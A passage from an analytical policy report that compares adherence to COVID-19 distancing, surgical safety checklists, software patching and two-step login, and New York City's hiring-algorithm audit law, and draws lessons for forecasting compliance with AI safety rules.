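| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Time spent at home (phone data) | −6.8 percentage points | −6.0 percentage points |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (phone data) | +19.3 percentage points | +15.6 percentage points |
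| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Distancing declined for about five months, at a slowing rate, and then recovered a little. The two survey measures of distancing combined fell by 15%, or by 12% after adjustment for trends in deaths, web searches about COVID and temperature. In the phone data, countries lost 44 to 46% of their initial change in behaviour, or about 35% after the same adjustment. The phone data probably give a better estimate of the size of the decline, because survey respondents' idea of what counts as "often" can shift over a year.

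Even the larger estimate of the decline in adherence would not have justified delaying lockdown in March 2020. A 44% loss over five months averages about 2% of initial adherence a week, and the survey figure averages less than 1%. Adherence fell faster at the start, but locking down a week earlier would still have reduced it only slightly, and would have cut deaths by an estimated 48%.

British critics of the fatigue theory nevertheless denied that compliance had fallen much. Michie and West (2020), in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, saw no downward trend in British compliance by October 2020 that could be called fatigue. In January 2021 Reicher and Drury, in *Pandemic fatigue*, reported that 90% or more of people followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. They thought the public underestimated compliance because the news covers house parties but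 not people staying at home.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who drops from the top of a five-point scale to the next point down still follows the rules most of the time, so the 90% figure can hold steady while the average falls. The researchers also measured different things. A person who meets five friends when the rules allow six is complying fully, but is also avoiding gatherings less than before. Petherick and colleagues adjusted for the strictness of the rules, but a national index of strictness can't capture every such detail. Their measure is more useful for predicting infections, while Reicher and Drury's is more relevant to predicting whether people will obey a rule, although it relies largely on self-reports.

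### Cheap habits and costly ones

Mask wearing rose while distancing fell. By the last period, the average mask score was 48% above its starting value, even after adjustment for mask rules. Petherick and colleagues suggest that people get used to a mask, as they did to seatbelts, whereas the burden of staying at home builds up. Something similar happened in Hong Kong during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Harvey notes that in 13 surveys between April and November, the use of masks and other hygiene measures stayed fairly stable while social distancing declined.

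The rise in mask wearing is probably a poor guide to adherence to other easy measures. Many countries were short of masks at the start, and official advice on them became clearer during the year, so mask wearing started unusually low. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, however, cites surveys in five cities in Australia, the UK and the US that found falling adherence to mask wearing as well as to other measures. It seems safer to conclude that adherence can last when a measure is easy but usually weakens when it is demanding.

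### Four causes that look like fatigue

People may follow a rule less because they see less risk, because the rules change or confuse them, because they lack the money or time, or because they are tired of it. All four produce a falling curve, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone which is the cause.

Lower perceived risk is the easiest of these to check, because researchers can ask the same people about their worries and their behaviour. In the Hong Kong surveys, worry about infection declined along with distancing, which could explain the decline without any fatigue. Petherick and colleagues had no direct measure of worry, so they adjusted for deaths, cases and web searches instead, which explained only part of the decline they found. They also argue that if perceived risk were the main cause, mask-wearing and distancing should have changed in similar ways, but they moved in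 opposite directions. This argument is weakened by the possibility that someone who feels safer in a mask may go out more.

People may break a rule because they misunderstand it rather than because they have tired of it, so researchers have to ask them what the rule is as well as whether they follow it. The BMJ's *The public aren't complacent, they're confused* (2021) blamed the British government for creating "alert fatigue". In a survey of more than 2,500 adults reported by UnHerd (2021), 50% said they had been "very aware" of the rules in the first six months of the pandemic, and 29% said they were very aware by December 2021. But weary people also stop following the news, so falling awareness may be a result of fatigue as well as a cause of lower adherence.

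People who are equally willing to follow a rule can differ in adherence because some lack the money or time. According to Reicher and Drury, the most deprived people in Britain were as motivated as the most affluent during the first lockdown, but six times as likely to leave home and a third as likely to self-isolate. Only about 18% of British people who were infected, or had been in contact with someone who was, isolated as required. Reicher and Drury contrast this with New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms, food and pet care, and adherence was as high as 95%. The New York figure comes partly from a personal communication with one of the mayor's advisers, so the gap may be smaller.

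These findings better explain why some people never complied than why others stopped. Money could explain why people stopped only if it ran out over time. *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a Spanish survey of 20,054 people between April and September 2020 that gives some sign of this. Psychological impact was the best predictor of adherence at the beginning, and economic impact mattered more by the end. Across countries, the pattern was the opposite of what we would expect if money were the main cause. Visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and by 14.7 in low-income ones. However, low-income countries had initially cut their visits by much less, so they had less adherence to lose.

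Weariness is the hardest to isolate. Harvey proposed treating it like muscle fatigue, so people should recover after a rest. Distancing did recover slightly in the autumn of 2020, after a summer of looser rules, but infections were rising again by then. After adjusting for deaths, searches and temperature, the recovery shrank from 15–19% of the earlier decline to 5–13%. The remaining recovery could be due to people recovering from weariness or to a change in risk that the adjustment missed.

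*Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* later introduced a direct measure of pandemic fatigue, which it defines as a gradually emerging weariness of the recommended behaviours and a loss of motivation to follow them, including keeping oneself informed. In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, those who were more fatigued reported following the recommendations less. People who had already stopped complying might have called themselves tired to excuse it, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 1,584 people, in which inducing a loss of motivation lowered people's intention to comply. The effect was on intentions, which, as the vaccine surveys showed, can be a poor guide to behaviour.

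Harvey concluded in November 2020 that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon". That went further than the evidence, which was mostly absent or ambiguous, and it depended on a narrow definition that excluded growing irritation with the rules and missing one's friends more each month. The fatigue scale would probably pick up both. So the critics were right that the government had no good evidence in March 2020 that people would tire within weeks, but a slower loss of motivation is real.

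Changes in enforcement could also have affected the adherence curves, but nobody collected systematic data on those changes across countries. In November 2026, Ireland's official evaluation of its pandemic response heard that deterrents had a "really, really small" effect on behaviour (Griffin, 2026, *Irish public acting together more effective in halting spread of covid*).

### Fatigue and political discontent

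People who are tired of a rule may keep following it and turn against the government that made it. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, using surveys from the United States and seven European countries in 2020 and 2021. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports that fatigue in these surveys increased with time, with stricter rules, and when the pandemic became less severe. According to Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States*, broad segments of the public came to support protests and worry about their political rights, and loneliness was an important source of the fatigue.

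*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, a separate panel study in four Western democracies, compared people with themselves over time. When someone's sense of the pandemic's burden grew, their support for the political system fell and they became more likely to believe misinformation, but their solidarity with other people did not weaken. This design rules out the possibility that people who tire easily were more discontented all along, but events such as a government scandal could still have made people both more tired and more hostile. Reactance, the resentment of compulsion discussed in the vaccination cases, can have similar results, but it can appear as soon as a rule is announced.

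### Rules that must last for years against a rare risk

A forecaster should first consider how burdensome a rule is each time someone follows it, and whether the burden accumulates. People may keep up an easy act for a long time once it becomes a habit. An approval prompt in an AI tool also takes only a moment, but it interrupts the user repeatedly, so adherence may follow the pattern for staying at home more than the pattern for wearing a mask.

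The pandemic data suggest that adherence to a burdensome rule falls substantially over the first five or six months and then recovers slightly. Extending the early decline in a straight line would be a mistake, because the measured decline had stopped by the autumn of 2020. If the 15% fall in the distancing surveys had continued at the same rate, it would have exceeded 70% after two years. How far adherence falls over several years is still uncertain, because the best data end in December 2020, when vaccination began.

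Adherence is harder to sustain against rare risks than it was against COVID-19. During the pandemic, rising deaths reminded people why the rules existed, and distancing recovered a little. Someone who guards for years against an event that never happens gets no such reminder. Jørgensen and colleagues found that fatigue grew both when rules were strict and when the danger receded. A demanding precaution against a risk that people seldom see combines both conditions.

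Evacuation orders may therefore be a better reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which a forecast starts. After several false alarms, people become less willing to leave home for a hurricane, wildfire or mudslide, and some die as a result. Harvey notes that they may be reasoning sensibly, since each false alarm suggests that the next order is less likely to precede a disaster. Harvey thought quarantine was different because it reduces infections, while evacuation does nothing to stop a hurricane. Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities fall somewhere in between. They can prevent harm, but a company that finds nothing year after year has little way of knowing whether the danger was small or its tests were poor. Its staff may also tire of the tests, and managers may come to see them as a waste of money.

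Distancing also declined less in countries where people generally trust strangers. Visits to shops and leisure venues there rose by at most 15.1 percentage points from their level in the first month, compared with 24.2 in countries with less trust. Trust in institutions made no meaningful difference. Petherick and colleagues suggest that people keep up the effort of distancing only if they expect others to do the same. This is a correlation between countries, and trusting countries differ in many other ways. But if it holds for companies, a developer's adherence to a burdensome precaution will depend partly on whether it can see that its rivals are still following theirs.

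## The surgical safety checklist: adopted on paper, used unevenly

During the pandemic, researchers had to infer from surveys and phone data whether millions of people were following the rules. In an operating room, a few professionals work within sight of one another, and all of them want the patient to live, so compliance with a cheap safety measure should be high. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Surgical Safety Checklist, whose 19 items the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation.

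| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | At least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional | The patient's identity, procedure and consent; a mark on the surgical site; a working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood; allergies; breathing risks; preparations for heavy blood loss |
| Time out, before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and procedure; what might go wrong; antibiotics within the past hour; the right scans on display |
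| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | A nurse leads, and the surgeon and anaesthesia professional join in | The name of the procedure; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment faults; concerns for the patient's recovery |

The checklist costs very little. Only the oximeters and antibiotics require significant resources, and *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that all eight hospitals in the first trial already had both. The rest of the checklist mainly requires busy people to stop and talk to one another. Each hospital introduced it within a month.

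### The eight-hospital study

The hospitals were in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, each until discharge or for 30 days. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

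The study also tracked six practices, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterwards. Even in a trial with enthusiastic local leaders, teams still left out at least one of the six for more than four patients in ten.

The results from individual hospitals are harder to interpret than the totals. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist very plausibly caused these changes. At one of the richer hospitals, teams carried out all six practices for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet the complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, but the researchers could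 not measure how often teams held them.

Alternatively, something besides the checklist may have improved. The study had no comparison group, because the researchers feared staff would carry the new habits from one operating room to the next. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the influence of long-term trends. They also acknowledged that people may work better when they know someone is studying them. Complications fell by about as much with an observer in the room as without one, but teams without an observer still knew about the study.

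### Ontario's near-perfect records

Britain's National Health Service launched a nationwide checklist programme within weeks of the study. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to publish the percentage of operations in which they used a checklist. Canada's accreditation body made checklists a required practice in January 2011. Ontario's hospitals reported 92% compliance in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that.

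*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the results of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted the checklist and the other starting three months after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. No hospital had a significant change in its death rate. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

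### Why the results differed

Critics of the Ontario study mostly blamed the way hospitals had used the checklist. Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He had a stake in the question, since his team helped develop the checklist and ran the eight-hospital study, but interviews with hospital staff support him. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in 2011, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said that nurses lean towards marking it complete, "otherwise the manager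 will say how come this case went ahead". Only a small share of the staff invited took part, and they may have been unusually frustrated. Urbach co-wrote the interview study, so the careless-use explanation did not come only from the checklist's defenders.

Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, but the survey did not establish how much these programmes involved. Staff elsewhere in Canada told Gagliardi and colleagues that they had learned of the checklist from a letter or memo, and many interviewees complained of little training.

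In a second article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) complained that few critics had considered that the checklist might be less effective than the early studies suggested. Earlier estimates implied that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, and several items on the list had been standard practice in North America for years.

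They also described a bias in some before-and-after studies. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. If a study counts only the patients whose checklist was complete, it leaves many of the sickest out of the "after" group, and the death rate falls even if the checklist does nothing. This distortion may be large. At one Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before for patients with a complete checklist, but 57% higher for those with none. A checklist can hardly prevent three-quarters of deaths, so much of that difference must come from which patients got it. This criticism applies less to the eight-hospital study, which enrolled consecutive patients whether or not their team had completed the checklist.

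Gawande also argued that the Ontario study was too small and too short. Many of its operations, such as eye surgery, hardly ever kill anyone, so a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. Urbach and colleagues had already argued in the study itself that more than 200,000 operations were enough to detect benefits as large as those in the earlier studies. Both are right, because they are describing effects of different sizes. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That rules out a benefit as large as the halving in the first study, but not the 18% reduction in deaths that Gawande cites from 74 American veterans' hospitals, which had given their teams a day of training.

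The argument about time is weaker. In the veterans' hospitals, deaths began to fall only after three months, about when Urbach and colleagues started collecting outcomes in Ontario. But Haynes and colleagues started in the first week of use and found a large improvement. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

Gawande cites Scotland as a place where a patient approach worked. It spent several years introducing the checklist, with a local champion in every hospital. By his account, surgical death rates there had been flat and then fell by an average of 0.06% a year, which presumably means percentage points. Ontario's fall, which was considered disappointing, was also 0.06 points, between two periods about nine months apart. The two places count different mixtures of operations, and neither had a comparison group. Even so, it is hard to justify treating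 the Scottish fall as proof that the checklist works and the Ontario fall as proof that it doesn't.

Differences between hospitals probably explain part of the gap too. In the first study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries. In the four in richer countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals were more like those in the richer countries, and they started with an even lower death rate.

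The most likely explanation is both that the checklist never halved deaths in well-equipped hospitals and that many Ontario teams used it carelessly. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, because nobody recorded what the teams did.

### What observers saw

Paper compliance means that records show people following a rule although they skipped the protective act or did it carelessly. Measuring it requires direct observation. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports observations of 294 operations at five British hospitals, where the checklist was mandatory and hospital audits showed high compliance. Teams attempted the time out in 87% of operations and the sign out in 9%. They communicated all the required information in only 55% of the time outs, so 48% of operations had a complete time out.

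Teams attempted the time out in 42% of operations at one of the five hospitals and in all operations at another. Rates hardly varied between surgical specialties, which suggests that the hospital's habits mattered more than the type of work. Gawande cited a British finding that teams followed critical elements in 9% of cases. If he meant this study, the figure describes only the sign out, and teams did considerably better on the time out.

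The gap between recorded and observed compliance can be much wider. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues audited their own hospital for *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021). The patient notes showed 100% compliance, but observers in the operating room found 3.5%.

Ontario still publishes its completion rate, which was 99.5% of operations in the first half of 2025, according to Ontario Health's *Surgical Safety Checklist Completion*. Hospitals report this themselves, and an operation counts only if the team completed all three phases, including the closing discussion that British observers rarely saw. The provincial rate has stayed between 98.4% and 99.7% in every half-year since 2019, including during the pandemic, so it cannot be used to identify which hospitals need help. Only 18 hospital sites now have a figure, while more than 100 have none.

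### Training and feedback

Brown and colleagues also tried to close the gap at their hospital. They replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff, and revised the procedure in response to complaints. After four rounds of changes, observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. Staff thought the new process made patients safer, but the published summary reports no effect on deaths or complications. The improvement also depended on observers, who are far more expensive than ticked forms.

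Whether better use saves lives is less certain. The best evidence that training helps comes from the veterans' hospitals, because researchers there had a comparison group. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, however, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching in which the death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections overall barely changed, and the bowel surgery result may be due to chance because several types of surgery were compared.

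Later reviews have not settled how much the checklist helps patients. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, by Armstrong, Dutescu and colleagues, found that only 38% of 300 studies described how teams completed the checklist. Among those, the benefits to staff communication and safety culture were clearer than the benefits to patients. *Safety of surgery* assessed the meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). They agreed in finding lower death and complication rates with the checklist, but the review rated overall confidence in their results as critically low.

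### Duties that consist of completing a document

AI rules often require a document, such as a risk assessment or model documentation, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. The surgical checklist protects patients through the conversation it prompts, and the form is only a by-product. An AI risk assessment likewise protects people through the testing and thinking behind it. A regulator can easily check that the document exists, just as Ontario can count ticked boxes on checklists.

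In the five-step account of compliance, a completion rate measures adoption, so a forecaster still has to estimate the rate of proper use. If the only evidence is a self-reported completion rate near 100%, a reasonable starting estimate for proper use is about 40%. Observers saw a full time out in 48% of British operations, the Dutch hospital completed the whole list in 39%, and the figure at Brown's hospital was 3.5%. The range around the estimate should be wide, since rates at the British hospitals alone varied across most of the scale from 0 to 100%.

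AI safety documents differ from surgical checklists in ways that could raise or lower the estimate. A developer might write a risk assessment only a few times a year, so boredom should be less of a problem than for a surgical team that repeats its checklist several times a day. Outsiders can also read a published assessment and notice gaps, which they can't do with a spoken checklist. But an AI developer usually has more to lose from an honest answer. A surgeon who discovers that an antibiotic was missed can give it within minutes, while a developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a product.

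The Ontario nurses' position is a warning for anyone designing such a rule. They had to confirm that colleagues, often senior ones, had done their part, and managers questioned incomplete forms but usually not false ones. An engineer who must file a risk assessment before a launch date is in a similar position. Publishing completion rates makes this worse, because it rewards ticking the box whether or not the check was done. Scores that rate AI companies on what they disclose share this weakness. New York City's hiring algorithm law ran into trouble at an earlier step, since few employers published the required audits.

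A rule can make false completion harder by requiring something that only the real work produces, such as raw results from tests that an outsider can rerun. It can also fund spot checks. This adds to the cost of a measure that looked nearly free. Even the original checklist trial had a full-time data collector at every hospital, a local project leader and visits from the lead researchers, none of which appear in the cost of a one-page form. Without such checks, a regulator investigating an AI accident would have a complete set of forms but, like the Ontario researchers, no way to tell whether the safety measure had failed or had never been used.

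## Software patches and two-step login: free protection, slow uptake

Computer security has unusually good data on compliance because outsiders can often test whether a computer on the internet has a particular flaw. A hospital, by contrast, can complete a form for a check that nobody did. The security data cover, among other things, two measures that are free to obtain, software patches and two-step login. A patch repairs a known flaw. The software's makers publish it, and the owner of each machine has to install it. Two-step login asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to get into an account.

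Software patches and two-step login both take some effort. An owner may have to restart a server to install a patch and then check that other programs still work. Two-step login adds a few seconds to some logins, and people who lose their phone can get locked out.

### Patching after Heartbleed and Log4Shell

On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could use it to read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. A patch came out the same day, and the flaw got heavy news coverage.

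Kudelski Security (2014) scanned the internet on four days in a row and reached about 30 million encrypted web servers each time. The number of vulnerable servers fell from 1.76 million on Thursday 10 April to 1.47 million on Sunday 13 April, dropping by 9.3% on the first day, 6.1% on the second and 2.4% on the third.

The weekend probably explains some of that slowdown, but patching didn't recover its early pace. At the first day's rate, about 5% of the vulnerable servers would have been left after a month. Errata Security's own scans found 600,000 vulnerable systems at disclosure and about 320,000, or 53%, a month later, according to TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers*. The two firms' totals differ a lot, and Errata thought its scan had missed some servers, but the gap between 5% and 53% is too wide for that to matter much. Attentive owners patch first, just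 as willing Germans got vaccinated first in 2021, and the machines left unpatched are often ones nobody looks after.

Popular websites did far better. Sucuri's *HeartBleed in the Wild* reported that none of the 1,000 most visited sites was vulnerable after ten days. In the same scan, Newsy reported, about 0.5% of the top 10,000 and 2% of the top million were vulnerable. Censys (2014), a company that scans the internet, found a similar rate for the top million on 16 April. It reported that 5.2% of the sites offering encrypted connections were vulnerable. Those sites made up 45% of the total, so the share of all sites was 2.3%.

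Patching levelled off after two weeks. Two months after disclosure, 3% of top sites with encrypted connections were still vulnerable, according to NYU lecture notes on the main academic study of Heartbleed.

That study, *The Matter of Heartbleed* by Durumeric and colleagues (2014), also examined a second task that got much less attention. An attacker might already have copied a server's private key, the secret with which a site proves its identity to visitors, so owners had to replace the key and its certificate as well as install the patch. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Fewer than one in eleven replaced both. A forecaster who counted patched servers would have missed this failure to use the measure properly.

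Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was harder to repair because many firms did not know they had the affected software. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that records what other software does, and programmers had built Log4j into thousands of products. The security company Wiz and the consultancy EY found that after ten days organisations had patched an average of 45% of their vulnerable cloud systems. Tenable, another security company, reported that the share of machines and programs with the flaw fell from 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% in October 2022.

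Yet 72% of the organisations in Tenable's data were still vulnerable somewhere. The 2.5% measures how much of the repair work was done, but the 72% is a better guide to risk, since an attacker may need only one way in. Tenable also found that 29% of the vulnerable systems had become vulnerable again after a full repair. This can happen when a firm installs a product that contains an old copy of Log4j, so owners had to keep complying after the first repair.

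### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of them affected every version released in the past decade. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but they went unfixed because no one could exploit them. In 2026 other researchers used AI to help build working attacks.

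The maintainers gave the patch to the biggest hosting companies before publishing it, so those companies could protect their customers' sites first. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went further and temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

Everyone else was much slower. The security firm Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million machines it had previously seen running vulnerable versions. By 27 October, six days after the release, 26.2% of those in the United States and 3.8% of those in China were running a fixed version, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026).

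These percentages understate how willing owners were, because many had no patch to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official fixes for PHP 8.2 and later, and none for 8.1 and older. *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026) reports that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older. Their owners had to move to a newer version, which can break a site's existing code, or find an unofficial fix. If the American machines had the usual mixture of versions, only about a quarter could have taken an official patch. So 26.2% could mean that nearly everyone with an official patch available installed it, or that some owners did the harder upgrade while others ignored an easy patch.

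Version numbers can be misleading because operating system suppliers often repair an old version without renumbering it. In *PHP2Shell*, sonic0002 (2026) points out that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04 still reports PHP 8.3.6, which looks vulnerable. Scans that rely on reported versions would count such a server as exposed. Heartbleed scans did not have this problem because they tested for the flaw directly.

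The table shows all the counts as the share of originally vulnerable systems that were still exposed. The groups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Flaw | Systems measured | Time since disclosure | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Servers in Errata's scans (TechRadar) | About a month | 53% |
| Log4Shell | Cloud systems (Wiz and EY) | 10 days | 55% |
| Log4Shell | Machines and programs (Tenable) | About 10 months | 25% |
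| PHP2Shell | American machines (EconoTimes) | 6 days | 74% |
| PHP2Shell | Chinese machines (EconoTimes) | 6 days | 96% |

When a fix is available for a known flaw, a reasonable starting estimate is that about half of the vulnerable systems are still exposed after a few weeks, and a sizeable minority for much longer.

The owners who delayed patching PHP mostly avoided harm. By 26 October, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attacks had worked against one researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there was no mass exploitation. The flaws were difficult to exploit, and Whittaker thinks the industry was lucky. Site owners may instead take the lack of harm as a reason to respond more slowly to the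 next warning, as people do after a hurricane misses them.

### Two-step login when it is optional

Professional server administrators usually handle patching, but ordinary users decide whether to turn on two-step login, and most don't when it is optional. Twitter introduced it in 2013 and reported that 2.3% of active accounts used it in the second half of 2020. About four in five of those relied on codes sent by text message, the least secure form. In January 2018, about seven years after Google began offering it, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that fewer than 10% of active accounts had it switched on. Even on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, only about 16.5% of active users used it in May 2022.

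These people had heard of hacking, and some had presumably lost an account to it. The protection cost them no money. Of the five steps to compliance, users dropped out mainly at adoption, and perhaps also at awareness, since plenty of them never open their security settings.

### Information, warnings, defaults and requirements

General information is the weakest of the four levers, and publicity works best on people who are already paying attention. Heartbleed got about as much publicity as a software flaw can get, yet half the vulnerable servers in Errata's scans were still exposed a month later.

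A warning sent to a particular owner works better. Durumeric and colleagues found about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable to Heartbleed weeks after its disclosure. They emailed the people responsible for one randomly chosen group and held back the emails to another. Over roughly the next week, 39.5% of the warned group patched, against 26.8% of the other. This is the best evidence on any of the levers because the warnings were assigned at random. The study's summary reports the relative increase, which is nearly 50%. The absolute increase was about 13 percentage points, and about 60% of the warned group still had not patched.

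Turning on two-step login by default protects people who would never get round to doing it themselves. In 2021 Google switched it on for over 150 million more people, who could opt out, and in February 2022 it reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. No information campaign for two-step login has come close to that number of people. However, Google started with accounts that already had a backup way to get in, such as a phone number, so the result may not extend to the remaining users, who would have been harder to switch over and more likely to lock themselves out. The reported fall is also Google's own figure, published without the data behind it.

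Administrators and hosting companies can also set defaults for many users at once. According to the NYU notes, exposure to Heartbleed dropped sharply when a single network patched many machines at the same time. One administrator's decision patched machines that thousands of separate owners might have taken months to patch. The early release of the PHP patch to large hosting companies relied on the same effect.

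Requirements produced the highest uptake. In 2022, GitHub announced that it would make two-step login compulsory for people who contribute code. It gave each group 45 days' notice and a short grace period, after which anyone who had not enrolled lost access to most of the site. In April 2024, it reported that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled. The requirement's effect was smaller than the jump from 16.5% to 95%, because the earlier figure covered all active users and contributors are more committed than most. The effect was still very large, and much larger than the gain from COVID-19 certificates, probably because most GitHub users without two-step login had never refused it and had just not set it up.

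Nobody has tried all four levers on the same people, so the ranking rests on comparisons between different groups. The differences are large enough to make the order fairly reliable, but how well each lever works depends on the protection. A default works only if the protection can run without the user's help, and a requirement works only if someone controls access to something the user wants.

 

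GitHub could shut people out of a site they needed, but nobody has that power over the world's servers. For the PHP flaws, the American security agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI could only advise most owners to patch immediately.

A high enrolment rate also does not guarantee that people use two-step login properly. In September 2022 an attacker with an Uber contractor's password sent repeated login requests to the contractor's phone. The contractor rejected them at first but eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

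### Who pays and who gets hurt

Installing a patch takes a server owner time and carries some risk, but if the owner doesn't install it, visitors' passwords can be stolen. Two-step login adds a step for a GitHub contributor, but without it, a hijacked account can spread malicious code to strangers who use the contributor's software. In both cases, the person deciding doesn't consider most of the harm because it falls on other people. Economists call this an externality.

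The Heartbleed data fit this explanation. The most visited sites had the most to lose from a breach, in customers and reputation, and all of the top 1,000 patched within ten days. They also had bigger technical teams, so incentives alone don't explain their speed.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that users who ignore security advice are often behaving sensibly. Following the advice takes everyone time every day, while only a few people ever suffer the attack it prevents, and banks usually refund the stolen money. If Herley is right, better explanations won't raise uptake much, because users already understand the tradeoff. His argument is weaker for two-step login, which takes only a few seconds and can protect an email account that can be used to get into all the user's other accounts.

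The same problem affects the people who make the patches. Companies all over the world use PHP without paying for it. Whittaker describes the foundation that maintains it as badly underfunded, with bug reports rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Patching a server is simpler than adopting most AI safety measures. The owner knows what the flaw is, can install a repair that removes it, and can then test the server. No comparable test shows that an AI model is safe, and experts disagree about which measures would make one safe. A company that wants to delay can cite that disagreement, whereas server owners had no such disagreement to cite over Heartbleed. A forecaster who starts from patching rates should therefore expect lower uptake for an unproven AI safeguard.

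However, the few companies that build the most capable models may comply faster, because they resemble the top 1,000 websites more than the millions of small ones. But those websites patched mostly to protect themselves, and patching did not put them at a disadvantage against rivals. An AI developer has a weaker reason to hurry if its safeguard mainly protects outsiders and might drive customers away.

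The lesson about defaults applies best to AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch on a content filter for every user at once, including people who have never heard of it, and can fix a weakness without waiting for users to install an update. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage because they can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. The PHP maintainers are in roughly the same position with version 8.1.

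Forecasting compliance with safeguards like these means predicting one company's decision as well as its users' behaviour. Google and GitHub had good reasons to turn on two-step login, since hijacked accounts cost them money and damaged trust. An AI developer may lose customers to a competitor if its default is strict, as may have happened with DALL·E 2, and may later loosen it. Some defaults, such as approval prompts in AI tools, still leave the decision to users, who may approve a request they should refuse, as the Uber contractor did.

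## New York City's hiring algorithm law: few audits were published

In July 2023, New York City became the first government in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic tools, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The law, Local Law 144, applies to employers, who deploy these tools to help with hiring. Most employers lease the software from vendors, and the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. The city also lacked the advantages GitHub had with two-step login, where GitHub always knew which contributors had turned it on and could lock out the rest.

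### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that other evidence supported. An employer must therefore audit software that ranks applicants if its recruiters weigh the ranking above everything else, but not if they weigh it equally with an interview.

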